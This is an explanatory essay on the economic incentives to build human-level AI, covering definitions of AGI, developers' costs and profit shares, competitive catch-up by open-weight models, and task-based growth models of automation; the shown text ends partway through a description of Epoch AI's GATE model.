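# Economic incentives to build human-level AI, and whether small useful steps can lead there

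## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that can do nearly all the work a person can do, at least as well and at no greater cost. Most of the industry calls it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Several companies have said they intend to build it, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Trying to build it requires chips, data centres, electricity and expensive researchers, and whoever pays for these usually wants a return.

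That raises two questions. The first is how much such a machine would cost to build, how much money it would make, and for whom. The second is whether developers can get there by an incremental path, meaning a series of AI systems that are each slightly more capable than the last and useful enough to pay for themselves. If they can't, they will have to either get through a stage that brings in no revenue or skip it with one large jump in capability.

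The questions of economic incentive and of whether small useful steps can lead to human-level AI have to be answered together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten successive systems lie between the present and human-level AI, and that each costs $10 billion to develop. If each earns $12 billion before the next replaces it, the developer never has more than $10 billion at stake. Investors can then fund each system for the profit they expect from it, without believing in human-level AI.

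Now suppose that the sixth, seventh and eighth systems earn nothing, because customers won't pay for their improvements over the fifth. The developer has saved $10 billion from the first five systems, but reaching the ninth costs $40 billion, so outsiders must put in $30 billion with no new product to sell in the meantime. If the chance of success is one in ten, and failure shows only at the end, the ninth system and anything it leads to must be worth more than $400 billion to the developer to justify the spending, and more still once investors allow for the wait. The longer the run of systems that earn nothing, the more the investment depends on what human-level AI would be worth, from hardly at all when every step pays to almost entirely when the run is long.

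When AI development produces nothing profitable for a while, other income can fund it, such as Google's search advertising revenue or a government's taxes. Every step could also be profitable without the series reaching human-level AI, if it ends with an excellent office assistant that still can't do most people's jobs. An incremental path to human-level AI therefore requires both that the steps are profitable and that they lead there, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

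### Defining the goal by work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages. It also doesn't specify whether physical work counts, which would make capable robots necessary as well as software. It covers reliability only through the word "autonomous". A system can outperform people on average and still fail badly in one case out of a hundred, and in many jobs an employer couldn't leave such a system unsupervised. The definition also omits cost. A system that does an accountant's work better than the accountant, but needs computing that costs $500 an hour, would fit the definition but replace very few accountants.

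Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford and one of the field's early leaders, had proposed a plainer measure in 2005, the employment test. He argued that machines with human-level AI could do most of the tasks people perform for pay, and he suggested measuring progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably. This definition is more useful than OpenAI's for a question about small steps, because it gives a fraction rather than a yes or no. It includes physical work, since roofing and nursing are paid jobs, and it includes reliability, since employers would judge whether a machine's work is acceptable. It also leaves out cost.

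The trouble with Nilsson's test is that it counts jobs, and each job is a bundle of tasks. A machine that can do 90% of the tasks in every job, but never the other 10%, scores zero if one counts jobs and 90% if one counts tasks. Which score better reflects the machine's economic value depends on how much the tasks it can do are worth without the rest. The remaining 10% may include a bottleneck task, which is one that AI cannot yet do and without which the output of the other tasks is worth little.

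Exams written for people are an unreliable test of whether a machine has human-level ability. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a chapter for the OECD, warned that test designers developed human exams to tell people apart or to judge whether a particular person is fit for something. Someone who passes a law exam can almost certainly also follow a conversation and remember last week's meeting, and examiners don't check because nearly every candidate can. We can't assume the same of a machine, which may score highly and still lack an ability that any human candidate would have.

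METR's *AGI*, a briefing by a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, collects several rival definitions. The earliest, from a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security, covers "any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. The companies' definitions leave out military work, though it may be a government's reason to pay. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed five levels for non-physical tasks only, from matching unskilled people to outperforming all skilled ones. METR uses the term only for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including difficult projects that last for months.

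Two other definitions on METR's list are economic. One is $100 billion in profits, which a 2024 press report attributed to Microsoft and OpenAI, and the other is world economic growth of 10%, a figure associated with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Neither is much help in a study of incentives, because using either means assuming the link between capability and payoff that is in doubt. A developer could conceivably earn $100 billion from systems well short of human level, or build a human-level system and earn very little because a rival gives away an equally good one.

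OpenAI itself has defined AGI in more than one way. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", a definition that doesn't mention work. In 2026 the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles that, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), focus more on the present and less on a future AGI than the charter did. OpenAI's *Our principles* also says the company expects to update its positions as it learns more. A claim that a company is near AGI, or past it, is therefore hard to assess until one knows which definition the speaker is using.

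Adding the condition "at no greater cost" fixes the definition's most important omission for this question, since an employer compares the cost of a machine with a worker's wage. Whether a system counts as human-level then depends on the price of chips and electricity and on what people earn, so the same system could qualify in Zurich, where wages are high, but not in Dhaka, where they are low. That seems right for a question about incentives, though it would be awkward for one about intelligence.

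### What the developer pays and what it keeps

Developers train a model by using large amounts of data to adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Training and inference both use compute, the industry's word for computing work and for the chips, data centres and power it requires.

Training is mostly a fixed cost: a developer that spends $1 billion on training a model has spent it whether ten people use the result or ten million. Inference is mostly a marginal cost, one that rises with each use: answering one more question might take another cent's worth of computing. If the developer charges two cents for that answer, it clears one cent, and it must sell 100 billion answers to get its $1 billion back. In general

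profit = (price − marginal cost) × quantity sold − fixed cost,

and competition works on the first bracket. Once a rival offers an equally good model, the price tends to fall towards the marginal cost, and the fixed cost then goes unrecovered however popular the product is. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware, push in the same direction. What a developer can earn from a frontier model (one of the most capable existing at a given time) thus depends heavily on how many months pass before others catch up.

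Generality can also help recover a model's cost. In his lecture slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson (2008) quoted Alan Turing's remark that nobody needs a different machine for each job, because a single universal one will do. Turing was talking about computers. If the same is true of trained models, the fixed cost of one model can be spread across accountancy, translation and programming, and a model too expensive for any one of these markets could still be profitable across all of them. How far this holds is an empirical question, since each trade may need its own data, testing and adaptation.

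The private return is what the developer earns from a system, and the social return is what everyone gains from it, including the developer. For example, a subscriber might pay $20 a month for an assistant that frees time worth $100 to her, while the developer spends $5 on inference. Ignoring training costs, the private return is $15 and the social return is $95, of which she gets $80. Appropriability is the share of the social return that the developer can keep as profit, about 16% here. Innovators have generally kept a small share of the value they created, which is one reason enormous value to the world doesn't by itself make an investment attractive.

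The private return can also exceed the social return. If the assistant replaces a clerk who finds no other work, part of the employer's saving is the clerk's loss, so the social return is smaller even though the developer still gets $15. If a system harms third parties, its developer may even profit while society as a whole loses. A strong private incentive to build something is therefore weak evidence of a high social return, and vice versa.

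### Two early sketches of the route

The British statistician I. J. Good repeatedly weighed the cost of such machines against their value, long before anyone could build one. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he argued that a good enough machine could design an even better one, and that people would no longer need to work after the resulting "explosion". This is an early statement of what is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better.

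Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times as much, but spending a small percentage more would then produce "the baby Newton and better". People could educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. Good estimated a very high cost because the human cortex has some ten billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites (the branches that receive signals). He added that he might have overestimated, because electronic components would work about a million times as fast as neurons. Even at the high figure, he judged the result "cheap at the price". He guessed the date would be 1978.

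Under this scheme, nearly all the money is spent before anything useful is produced. Good's lizard cannot even play draughts, so it is hard to see who would buy one, and a machine baby would be little more useful to an employer. But Good also described work that paid for itself. He expected the applications of ordinary programs to multiply rapidly during the 1960s, though he acknowledged that programming techniques alone might not be enough and that builders might need something more like a brain. He thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling. If it did have one, machines would be "merely fantastically useful" for finding information, translating, and writing music and poetry that gifted people would find uninspired. The essay does not show that the useful programs would develop into the brain-like machine, or that selling them would finance it.

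A few years later he took up an objection from the British computing pioneer B. V. Bowden, who saw no point in building a machine with merely human intelligence when human brains were easier to come by. Good (1966) agreed, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, that a machine capable only of ordinary intellectual work would be "uneconomical". But he thought that if people could build such a machine at all, they could build an ultraintelligent one for perhaps double the cost. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. On this view, human-level AI is not worth building for its own sake, and a sensible investor would fund it only as part of the cost of an ultraintelligent machine.

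Good's ratios (many times for the baby, a small percentage for Newton, double for ultraintelligence) were guesses with no measurements behind them. His concession to Bowden also assumes that each machine is expensive and replaces one person. Software can be copied, so if a trained model runs in a million copies, the fixed cost per copy may be small, and a merely human-level system becomes profitable once an hour of its inference costs less than an hour of someone's wages. Bowden's objection then depends on marginal cost, and cheaper computing could overcome it without ultraintelligence.

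Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, counted on such a fall in the price of computing. Early on, he calculated that a typical computer of the day had about a millionth of the power of a human brain. He expected expensive computers to match the brain's power within a decade and inexpensive ones to match it by the end of the century. In the 1990s he sketched four generations of commercial robots, roughly a decade apart, with minds comparable to those of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human. The first would follow fixed programs for chores such as cleaning and delivery, the second would learn from success and failure, the third would rehearse actions in a model of the world, and the fourth would reason. Sales of each generation would pay for work on the next.

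Good and Moravec both begin with a machine about as capable as a lizard, but only Moravec gives it a use that people would pay for, cleaning floors. That difference accounts for nearly all of their disagreement over whether an incremental path exists. Moravec's predicted order of products has not held up well, since machines that write essays and computer programs reached a mass market before general-purpose household robots. His financial mechanism doesn't depend on that order, though. It requires only a sequence of products in which each one finds enough buyers and the work on it carries over to the next.

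Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of this question. Estimates of what human-level AI would be worth can show whether it would justify a long period without revenue, but not whether there is such a period. Economic models show what follows from an assumption about how easily machines replace people, or about how rivals respond to one another, and leave open whether the assumption is true. Company accounts are the best evidence of whether the steps so far have paid, though they can't show whether later ones will. Conceptual arguments, such as the researcher Paul Christiano's that a slightly worse version of a powerful system will usually come first, can reveal an overlooked premise, and the history of other technologies can show how often such a premise has held. Capability measurements show how large the steps are, but estimating their economic value requires workplace studies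 that compare people who use AI with people who don't. Developers' records of AI doing AI research are also relevant, because a system can be worth building for the developer's own use even if nobody else ever buys it, but outsiders can check few of these records.

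## Estimates of what human-level AI would be worth, and to whom

Estimates of what human-level AI would be worth usually start from the total wages paid worldwide. If a machine could do the same work as people, employers would pay up to the equivalent wages for it, and its developers could collect part of that total.

World output came to $118.35 trillion in 2025, according to World Bank data republished in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026). The United Nations' *Reduced inequalities* puts labour's share of output at 52.6%. Rounding that down to a half, workers earn about $59 trillion a year. If AI did a tenth of their work, that tenth would be worth $5.9 trillion a year at present wages. Developers who kept 10% of that as profit would make $590 billion a year. William Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that American innovators had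 kept only 2.2% of the gains from their innovations. At that share, the developers would make about $130 billion a year.

| Share of paid work done by AI | Worth at present wages, per year | Developers' profit at 2.2% | Developers' profit at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.59 trillion | $13 billion | $59 billion |
| 10% | $5.9 trillion | $130 billion | $590 billion |
| 50% | $29.5 trillion | $650 billion | $2.95 trillion |

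These figures are the combined profits of all developers, and the largest is more than 200 times the smallest. Using the exact labour share would raise each figure by about 5%, which is small compared with that range.

The starting figure also covers more than wages. Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026), which draws on the same kind of International Labour Organization estimates, explains that the measure includes what self-employed people earn from their own work. So the $59 trillion includes the earnings of a farmer who works her own land, though she pays no wages that could go to an AI developer instead. The total averages about $16,000 a year for each of the world's 3.6 billion workers. Many earn far less, and a machine would have to be very cheap to compete with them. But $590 billion a year is only about $14 a month per worker, so the middle row of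 the table doesn't require an extraordinary price.

The gain from replacing a worker with a machine is also smaller than the worker's wages. An employer who replaces a clerk paid $50,000 with a system that needs $10,000 of computing saves at most $40,000, and the developer's profit has to come out of that saving.

Developers use such large totals when they raise money. Mint reported that the share prospectus of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, cited an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI would have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031. Anthropic said this figure was probably too low. If the total covers six years, it averages a little under $4 trillion a year, the same order of magnitude as the $5.9 trillion above. But economic impact is not revenue, and a company selling its shares has an incentive to present a large number.

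### Why the present wage bill is not the prize

A bigger problem with the estimate is that it holds prices constant. Suppose a translation agency charges $100 per document, of which $80 pays the translator and $20 covers everything else. A model then does the translator's part for $4 of computing. Competition between agencies pushes the price towards $24. If customers respond by ordering twice as many documents, they spend $48 instead of $100, and $8 of computing replaces $80 in wages. Most of the gain goes to the people who buy translations. Even if they ordered ten times as many documents, the computing would cost $40, half the old wage bill.

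A developer with the only such model could charge far more than $4. Agencies would pay up to about $80 per document, because their alternative is still a translator. Once a second developer offers an equally good model, that rival's price becomes the limit. So wages cap the price of AI only as long as a person is the next-best option. This cap can also fall, because agencies won't pay $80 for the model if translators who have lost work offer to do a document for $50.

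Human-level AI could also be worth more than the wage bill, because people now get paid only for things that somebody already knows how to make. In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) imagines that the ancient Greeks had automated every job they had, from herding sheep to making pots. They would have had plenty of leisure but no modern medicine, and more free pots would eventually have added little value. He argues that most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services. Machines that could invent such goods might be worth more than all the wages they replaced, while machines that only did existing work more cheaply might earn their developers much less.

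### What innovators have kept

Nordhaus's 2.2% is his estimate of the share of the savings from an innovation that innovators kept over the innovation's whole life, with later gains discounted. People often misquote it as a yearly share of revenue. He studied American nonfarm business from 1948 to 2001. A firm that finds a cheaper way to make something can hold its price and keep the saving as profit, or competition can force the price down and pass the saving to buyers. Nordhaus used aggregate data on productivity, prices and profits to infer how much of the saving producers kept as profit above a normal return on capital. He estimated that they kept about 7% at first and that this share then shrank by about 20% a year.

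Applied to the $5.9 trillion, those two numbers give about $413 billion in the first year and $135 billion five years later, if the developers release nothing new. So $130 billion a year may be too low for a new technology and too high for an old one. The 10% share in the worked example is higher than even Nordhaus's starting figure, and anyone who uses it should explain why AI would be more profitable than the average postwar innovation.

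AI developers might keep a larger share of the value they create than Nordhaus's figure suggests. His figure averages over a whole economy, including countless small improvements that competitors could see and copy at once. Few firms can afford to train a frontier model, and the developer can keep the model on its own servers and sell only the answers. But developers might also keep a smaller share. Someone who obtains a model's parameters can copy it exactly, which nobody can do with a steel mill, and competitors can train their own models on a closed model's answers, a technique called distillation. Historical evidence can't show which effect is stronger, but recent measurements of prices and of the distance between competitors offer some evidence.

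### What erodes the developers' share

The price of a given level of AI capability has fallen very quickly. According to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, the cheapest model that matched GPT-3.5, OpenAI's 2022 model, on a broad exam-style test cost $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less. It also includes a January 2025 analysis of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

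Falling prices don't necessarily reduce a developer's profit margin. If computing gets cheaper at the same rate, the developer keeps the same percentage of a smaller price, and it may sell far more. But it can't rely on income from an old model for long. To keep charging high prices, it has to keep offering something that cheaper models can't yet do.

How long a leading developer can profit from its lead depends on how quickly competitors catch up. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how far the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones, using its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed models had not been clearly better. The average lag was four months, and the average gap in score was 8 points, about the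 distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, put the average lag at three months.

Four months is probably too low. Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up once the difference was within statistical error, and when it required a strictly higher score, the lag became six months. Epoch also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them harder for public ones, and that leading companies sometimes hold back their best models. Its more specialised comparisons from autumn 2026 gave longer lags of about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs and six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

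Whether a developer's lead lasts four months or six can determine whether it recovers its training costs within a year. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer makes a profit of $1 billion a month before training costs while nobody can match its model, and $100 million a month afterwards. Over a year, it would make $4.8 billion with a four-month lead and $6.6 billion with a six-month lead. If the model cost $5 billion to train, only the six-month lead would cover that within the year.

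Closed competitors usually catch up even sooner. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports from Epoch's data that first place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. These figures are for individual models, so a company can stay ahead for longer by replacing its own leading model. The Decoder also notes that recent changes at the top have come with smaller jumps in capability. Customers may not notice some of these jumps, so a small lead in the index may be worth little to them.

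These averages may hide variation that affects profits. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the AI and chip industries, divides language model development into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps). In its account, one developer pulled ahead with a new method at the start of each era, and the others worked out what it had done and caught up. If that is right, most of the extra profit comes in bursts after a real advance, and a developer that only refines a known method can expect competition almost at once.

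Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a recent example of the catching-up phase. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, reported that it ranked third on one widely used index, behind only the top Anthropic and OpenAI models, and at a lower price, although Moonshot had far fewer resources. Interconnects attributed this mainly to Moonshot's work on scaling known methods, and relatively little to distillation, which is training on another model's answers, so American companies would not have prevented it by keeping their models' answers from competitors.

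Some customers are turning to cheaper models. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the chief executive of the software company Kong said the use of open-weight models had surged over the previous quarter because flagship models were "too expensive". Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, compared using a frontier model for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods", and said cheaper models that are good enough for many routine tasks can cost up to 50 times less. These remarks come from only two executives, but they fit the translation agency example, in which nobody pays $80 once something adequate costs $4.

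### What protects it

Compute is a developer's most solid protection against competitors. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) shows that Anthropic spent over ten times more on it in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and the gap was even wider for OpenAI. A developer with less compute can run fewer experiments and train smaller models, though Kimi K3 suggests that this slows a competitor down without stopping it. Compute also limits how far open-weight models can lower prices, since someone still has to pay for the chips that run them. While there are too few chips to serve everyone, prices can stay well above the cost of the electricity and hardware used for each answer. Much of that margin may go to chipmakers or data-centre owners, though, and a developer that rents its compute gets little of it.

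Customers may also find it hard to switch suppliers. A bank that has connected a model to its records, tested it against its rules and trained its staff to use it would have to repeat much of this work with another supplier. If switching costs $1 million and the bank expects to use the new model for two years, a competitor with an equally good model must charge over $500,000 a year less than the current supplier. The lock-in is weaker for customers who just send a model questions and get back answers, since they can send the same questions to any other model. The shift towards open-weight models that Axios describes took about three months, which suggests that customers can switch quickly for routine work.

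Developers can also restrict access to their best models. Fewer users means less material for distillation, and a developer that keeps a model to itself can use it in its own research while competitors still sell products based on weaker ones. Or it can charge high prices to a small group of approved customers. Epoch lists commercial and competitive reasons for withholding models, alongside safety. Restricting access means giving up sales, which is easier for a company with other income than for one that has to repay investors from the model's sales.

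These protections give a developer a lead of months, not a permanent hold on the market. Equivalent products lose most of their price within two years, so a lead of months may be enough to make a model profitable. Present evidence doesn't support applying a fixed share, whether 2.2% or 10%, to the wage bill of a world with human-level AI. By then the lags could be much longer or have vanished, depending on whether the leading systems speed up their developers' own research and on what governments allow.

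### Why the payoff may favour general systems

The estimate so far treats AI's share of the work as one quantity, but a developer could reach a tenth of the world's work with one general model or with a thousand narrow ones. Spreading one model's fixed cost over many trades is an example of economies of scope, and it can determine which models get built. Suppose a model could earn $300 million, after inference costs, in each of ten trades. A narrow model for one trade costs $400 million to develop, so nobody builds one. A general model costs $2 billion to develop, plus $50 million to adapt to each trade, for a total of $2.5 billion. It would earn $3 billion across the ten trades, so it is worth building even though it costs five times as much to develop as a narrow model.

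The saving is larger if skills carry over from one trade to another. A model that has learned to follow a long contract may need less training to follow a long medical record. In that case, adapting the model to each new trade costs less than adapting it to the last. If no skills carry over, the general model has no advantage over ten narrow ones.

Generality has a second commercial benefit within a single job. Brynjolfsson notes that narrow systems often do well until something unusual happens, so an employer who expects unusual cases has to keep a person on hand. His example is radiology, where reading mammograms is one of 27 tasks and others include comforting patients and planning care with other doctors. In 2018 he, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock examined 950 occupations and found that machine learning could do some of the tasks in most of them, but could not do all the tasks in any of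 them. That study predates today's language models, so it is no guide to what machines can do now. But an employer may still need a radiologist for a single task that a system can't do, however much faster the system makes her at the other 26. The developer therefore gains by extending the system to the tasks it can't yet do, and each extension takes it closer to human-level AI.

However, a general model usually costs more to run. Krikorian's Ferrari analogy is an argument for small models, and a pocket calculator multiplies more cheaply than any language model. The market could plausibly have a few expensive general systems for varied or unfamiliar work and many cheap systems for routine work. The more of the world's work turns out to be routine, the less buyers would spend on general systems.

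### Do firms have too much incentive to imitate workers?

Brynjolfsson argues that technologists, businesses and governments all have too much incentive to automate what people do and too little to augment them, meaning to help them do things they couldn't do before. He writes of "human-like" rather than human-level AI because he thinks intelligence has many dimensions, with no single human level to reach. He worries about the trap in the paper's title, in which people who are no longer needed for production lose their bargaining power and then have no way to claim a share of the wealth that the machines create.

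In his account, researchers like to imitate people because a human skill is already known to be possible and useful. Managers like it because labour is the largest cost in almost every company's budget, and because using a machine for a single task requires little reorganisation and is easy to test. Governments add to the bias by taxing labour more heavily than capital. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains, and a company without employees also pays no payroll tax.

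The incentive can be excessive in the economist's sense, meaning that a firm can profit from replacing a worker even when the two of them end up worse off overall. In an invented example, a firm replaces a worker who costs $50,000 a year with a system that uses $45,000 of computing, and saves $5,000. If the worker can then find only a job that pays $35,000, she loses $15,000, and together they are $10,000 worse off. The firm still goes ahead because it doesn't bear her loss. Suppose the firm could instead spend $20,000 on training that would let her produce $30,000 more. She could get $15,000 of that as a raise, from this employer or a competitor, so the firm would lose $5,000 on training that is worth $10,000 to the two of them. Brynjolfsson himself makes the general point about training, and wants governments to subsidise it.

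*The Turing Transformation* (Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, 2023) argues that Erik Brynjolfsson draws the line between automation and augmentation in the wrong place, because automating a task for one group can raise the value of another group's skills. Satellite navigation imitated a skill that experienced taxi drivers had spent years learning, and it let many other people drive for a living. This hurt the experts' earnings but helped the newcomers, and a policy against imitating human skills would have prevented it. The argument works well for a machine that takes over one scarce skill, but less well for human-level AI, which would also take over the driving.

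Katya Klinova shares the concern about labour-saving AI, but had already noted in *Governing AI to Advance Shared Prosperity*, a draft chapter from 2021, that nobody can reliably predict which technologies will reduce the demand for workers. Self-driving software may displace drivers on ordinary roads and also let people reach places too dangerous for a human driver. Developers can call almost any product "augmenting", and some use the label to sell workplace surveillance. Brynjolfsson concedes in a note that the distinction can be tricky in practice, which is why he prefers broad measures such as equal tax treatment to rules about particular technologies.

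His Greek example is also limited as a guide to human-level AI. The machines he imagined could do every job that existed at the time but could not invent a new one. A machine that can do nearly all the work people do can also do the work of engineers, scientists and entrepreneurs, so it could develop new products as well as make existing ones. The claim that automation creates less value than augmentation is therefore strong for narrow automation but weak for human-level AI. His concern about bargaining power, however, becomes more serious as machines become able to do more of the work.

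World data don't yet show a large shift of income away from labour, whose share fell only from 53.0% to 52.6% over ten years. The United Nations notes that the steepest decline came in 2023, at the peak of post-pandemic inflation, with signs of a gradual recovery since. These data are weak evidence about incentives to automate, which could be excessive long before machines are good enough for firms to act on them. Brynjolfsson's description of how managers buy is the part of his argument most relevant to the incremental path. If managers prefer to automate one task at a time and can measure the result quickly, a developer can find customers before it finishes a human-level machine. But a hospital will pay less for a machine that does 26 of a radiologist's 27 tasks than for one that does them all, because it still needs the radiologist.

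## Growth models: what partial and full automation pay

A hospital would pay less to automate 26 of a radiologist's tasks than all 27, and how much less depends on how badly it needs the last one. Economists use growth models to make the same calculation for a whole economy, estimating how much more it would produce if machines took over a tenth of all tasks, half of them, or every one. That extra output is the social return to automation, and most of the models don't specify how much of it a developer would keep.

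### The task model, with a worked example

In the task model, output comes from many kinds of task, and either people or machines can do each of them. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below one, every task is essential. Unlimited free legal advice doesn't repair a roof, and output stays finite however abundant the other tasks become. If all tasks are equally important and x is the amount of each that gets done, output Y is

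Y = [average of x^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

At σ = 0.5 this simplifies to 1/Y = average of 1/x.

Suppose an economy has ten tasks and 100 workers, with ten workers on each task. Let x be the amount done of each task, starting at 1. Output is 1 divided by the average of 1/x, so it also starts at 1. Now machines start doing five of the tasks, for free and in unlimited amounts. For those five, 1/x drops to zero, so the average falls to 0.5 and output doubles. The 50 workers who did those tasks can move to the other five. With 20 workers on each, x rises to 2 and 1/x falls to 0.5 there, so the average over all ten tasks falls to 0.25 and output is four times its original level. If machines do nine of the tasks, all 100 workers can do the tenth, and output is 100 times its original level.

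When machines do a fraction f of the tasks and the workers move to the remaining ones, output is 1/(1−f)² times its old level. For other elasticities σ below one, the exponent is 1/(1−σ) instead of 2. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) use an elasticity of 0.3, which gives smaller gains. The table shows output as a multiple of its old level.

| Share of tasks done by machines | σ = 0.5, displaced workers idle | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers move |
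|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.23 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 5 | 25 | 10 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 27 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 720 |

In this model, automating the first few tasks raises output, but automating later ones raises it far more. At an elasticity of 0.5, automating the first 10% of tasks adds 23% to output, while going from 80% to 90% quadruples it.

For a given elasticity, these figures are upper bounds. They assume that the machines cost nothing and can do unlimited amounts of each task, that displaced workers are immediately as good at their new jobs as the people already doing them, and that nobody needs more land, materials or equipment. If the machines did only as much of each automated task as people then did of each remaining one, automating half the tasks would double output instead of quadrupling it. If the machines did only as much as the workers they replaced,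 and those workers found nothing else to do, output wouldn't rise at all.

In the example, the workers on the remaining tasks receive the entire gain, because a machine that works for free earns nothing. A sole supplier of the machines could charge up to 23% of the old output for automating the first tenth of the tasks, but competition would push that down. Jones and Tonetti point to computers as a precedent. A computer chip holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers peaked at about 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0%. The price fell faster than the quantity grew, as one would expect with an elasticity below one. If AI makes some kinds of thinking as abundant as arithmetic, its suppliers' share of income could shrink in the same way.

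### Automation that arrives gradually

The table treats each machine as free from its first day, but most machines get cheaper gradually. Jones and Tonetti show that this changes when a step pays off. In an invented example, a firm spends $5 on a clerk's time for each invoice and switches to software once the software also costs $5. The firm saves nothing at first, but if the software costs $2.50 two years later, it saves half. So a gradual step is worth almost nothing to its first buyers initially, and becomes more valuable as the machine improves relative to the clerk. Similarly, the developer can't charge more than $5, so it makes a profit only once its own costs fall below that.

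Their reconstruction of American business since 1950 suggests that most of the value came this way. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If firms had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, the country would have missed 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. These numbers are uncertain, because the two economists measured how many tasks firms had automated in each period by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. They call this measurement "heroic" and label the draft preliminary.

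The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, an undated paper from 1998 or later, worked out what happens if the process continues until machines can do everything. In his simplest version, labour accounts for 25% of production, computers for 2% and other capital for 50%. The population grows by 1.5% a year and general technology by 1%, while the price of computers halves every two years, a continuous fall of 34.7% a year. Yearly growth is then

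(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.50 − 0.02) = 4.3%.

Once machines can replace workers, labour's 25% joins the computers' 2%:

(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.50 − 0.27) = 45%.

In this growth model, the economy's doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. A quarter of production comes to depend on something that rapidly gets cheaper instead of on a slowly growing population, and the economy reinvests part of the proceeds.

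Hanson then replaced the sudden switch with a range of jobs, ordered by how large an advantage people have over computers. Computers take over the jobs with the smallest human advantage first, then others as computer prices fall. Growth rises with the share of jobs that computers do, and no particular date marks the invention of machine intelligence. The transition can still be quick. If people's advantage is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the one at the 25th, computers could go from doing a quarter of the jobs to three quarters in four years, provided that output per person grew by 22% a year over that period.

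Each step on this incremental path has a buyer, but two assumptions make the path easy. The first is that computers get cheaper at a fixed rate whether or not anyone earns a return on making them cheaper, so nobody has to finance the next step. The second is that the elasticity of substitution between jobs is exactly one, so the work still left to people slows growth only mildly. In Hanson's example, keeping a fifth of labour's former share for people lengthens the doubling time from 18 months to 27. At an elasticity of 0.5 or 0.3, the same remaining work would eventually hold back the rest of the economy.

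His results are also very sensitive to how technology improves. In a variant where technology improves with production experience, lowering labour's share from 25% to 24.1% cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. An economy that close to explosive growth would presumably have shown some sign of it, so I put little weight on that version.

### When output has to pay for the compute

In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model that anyone can run online with their own assumptions, better AI doesn't arrive by itself. Someone has to invest in it, and the money has to come from the economy's output. The model works as a loop:

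1. Spending on chips, chip factories, data centres and research produces effective compute. This measure counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, so an algorithm that needs half the computing for the same result doubles it.
2. Effective compute buys automation. Using more of it for training lets AI do more kinds of task, and using more for inference lets it do more of each.
3. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output goes back into compute and research.

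The loop slows down because tasks that AI can't yet do hold back the others, building data centres quickly costs extra, and energy eventually runs short. Users can also choose whether displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks or all leave the workforce.

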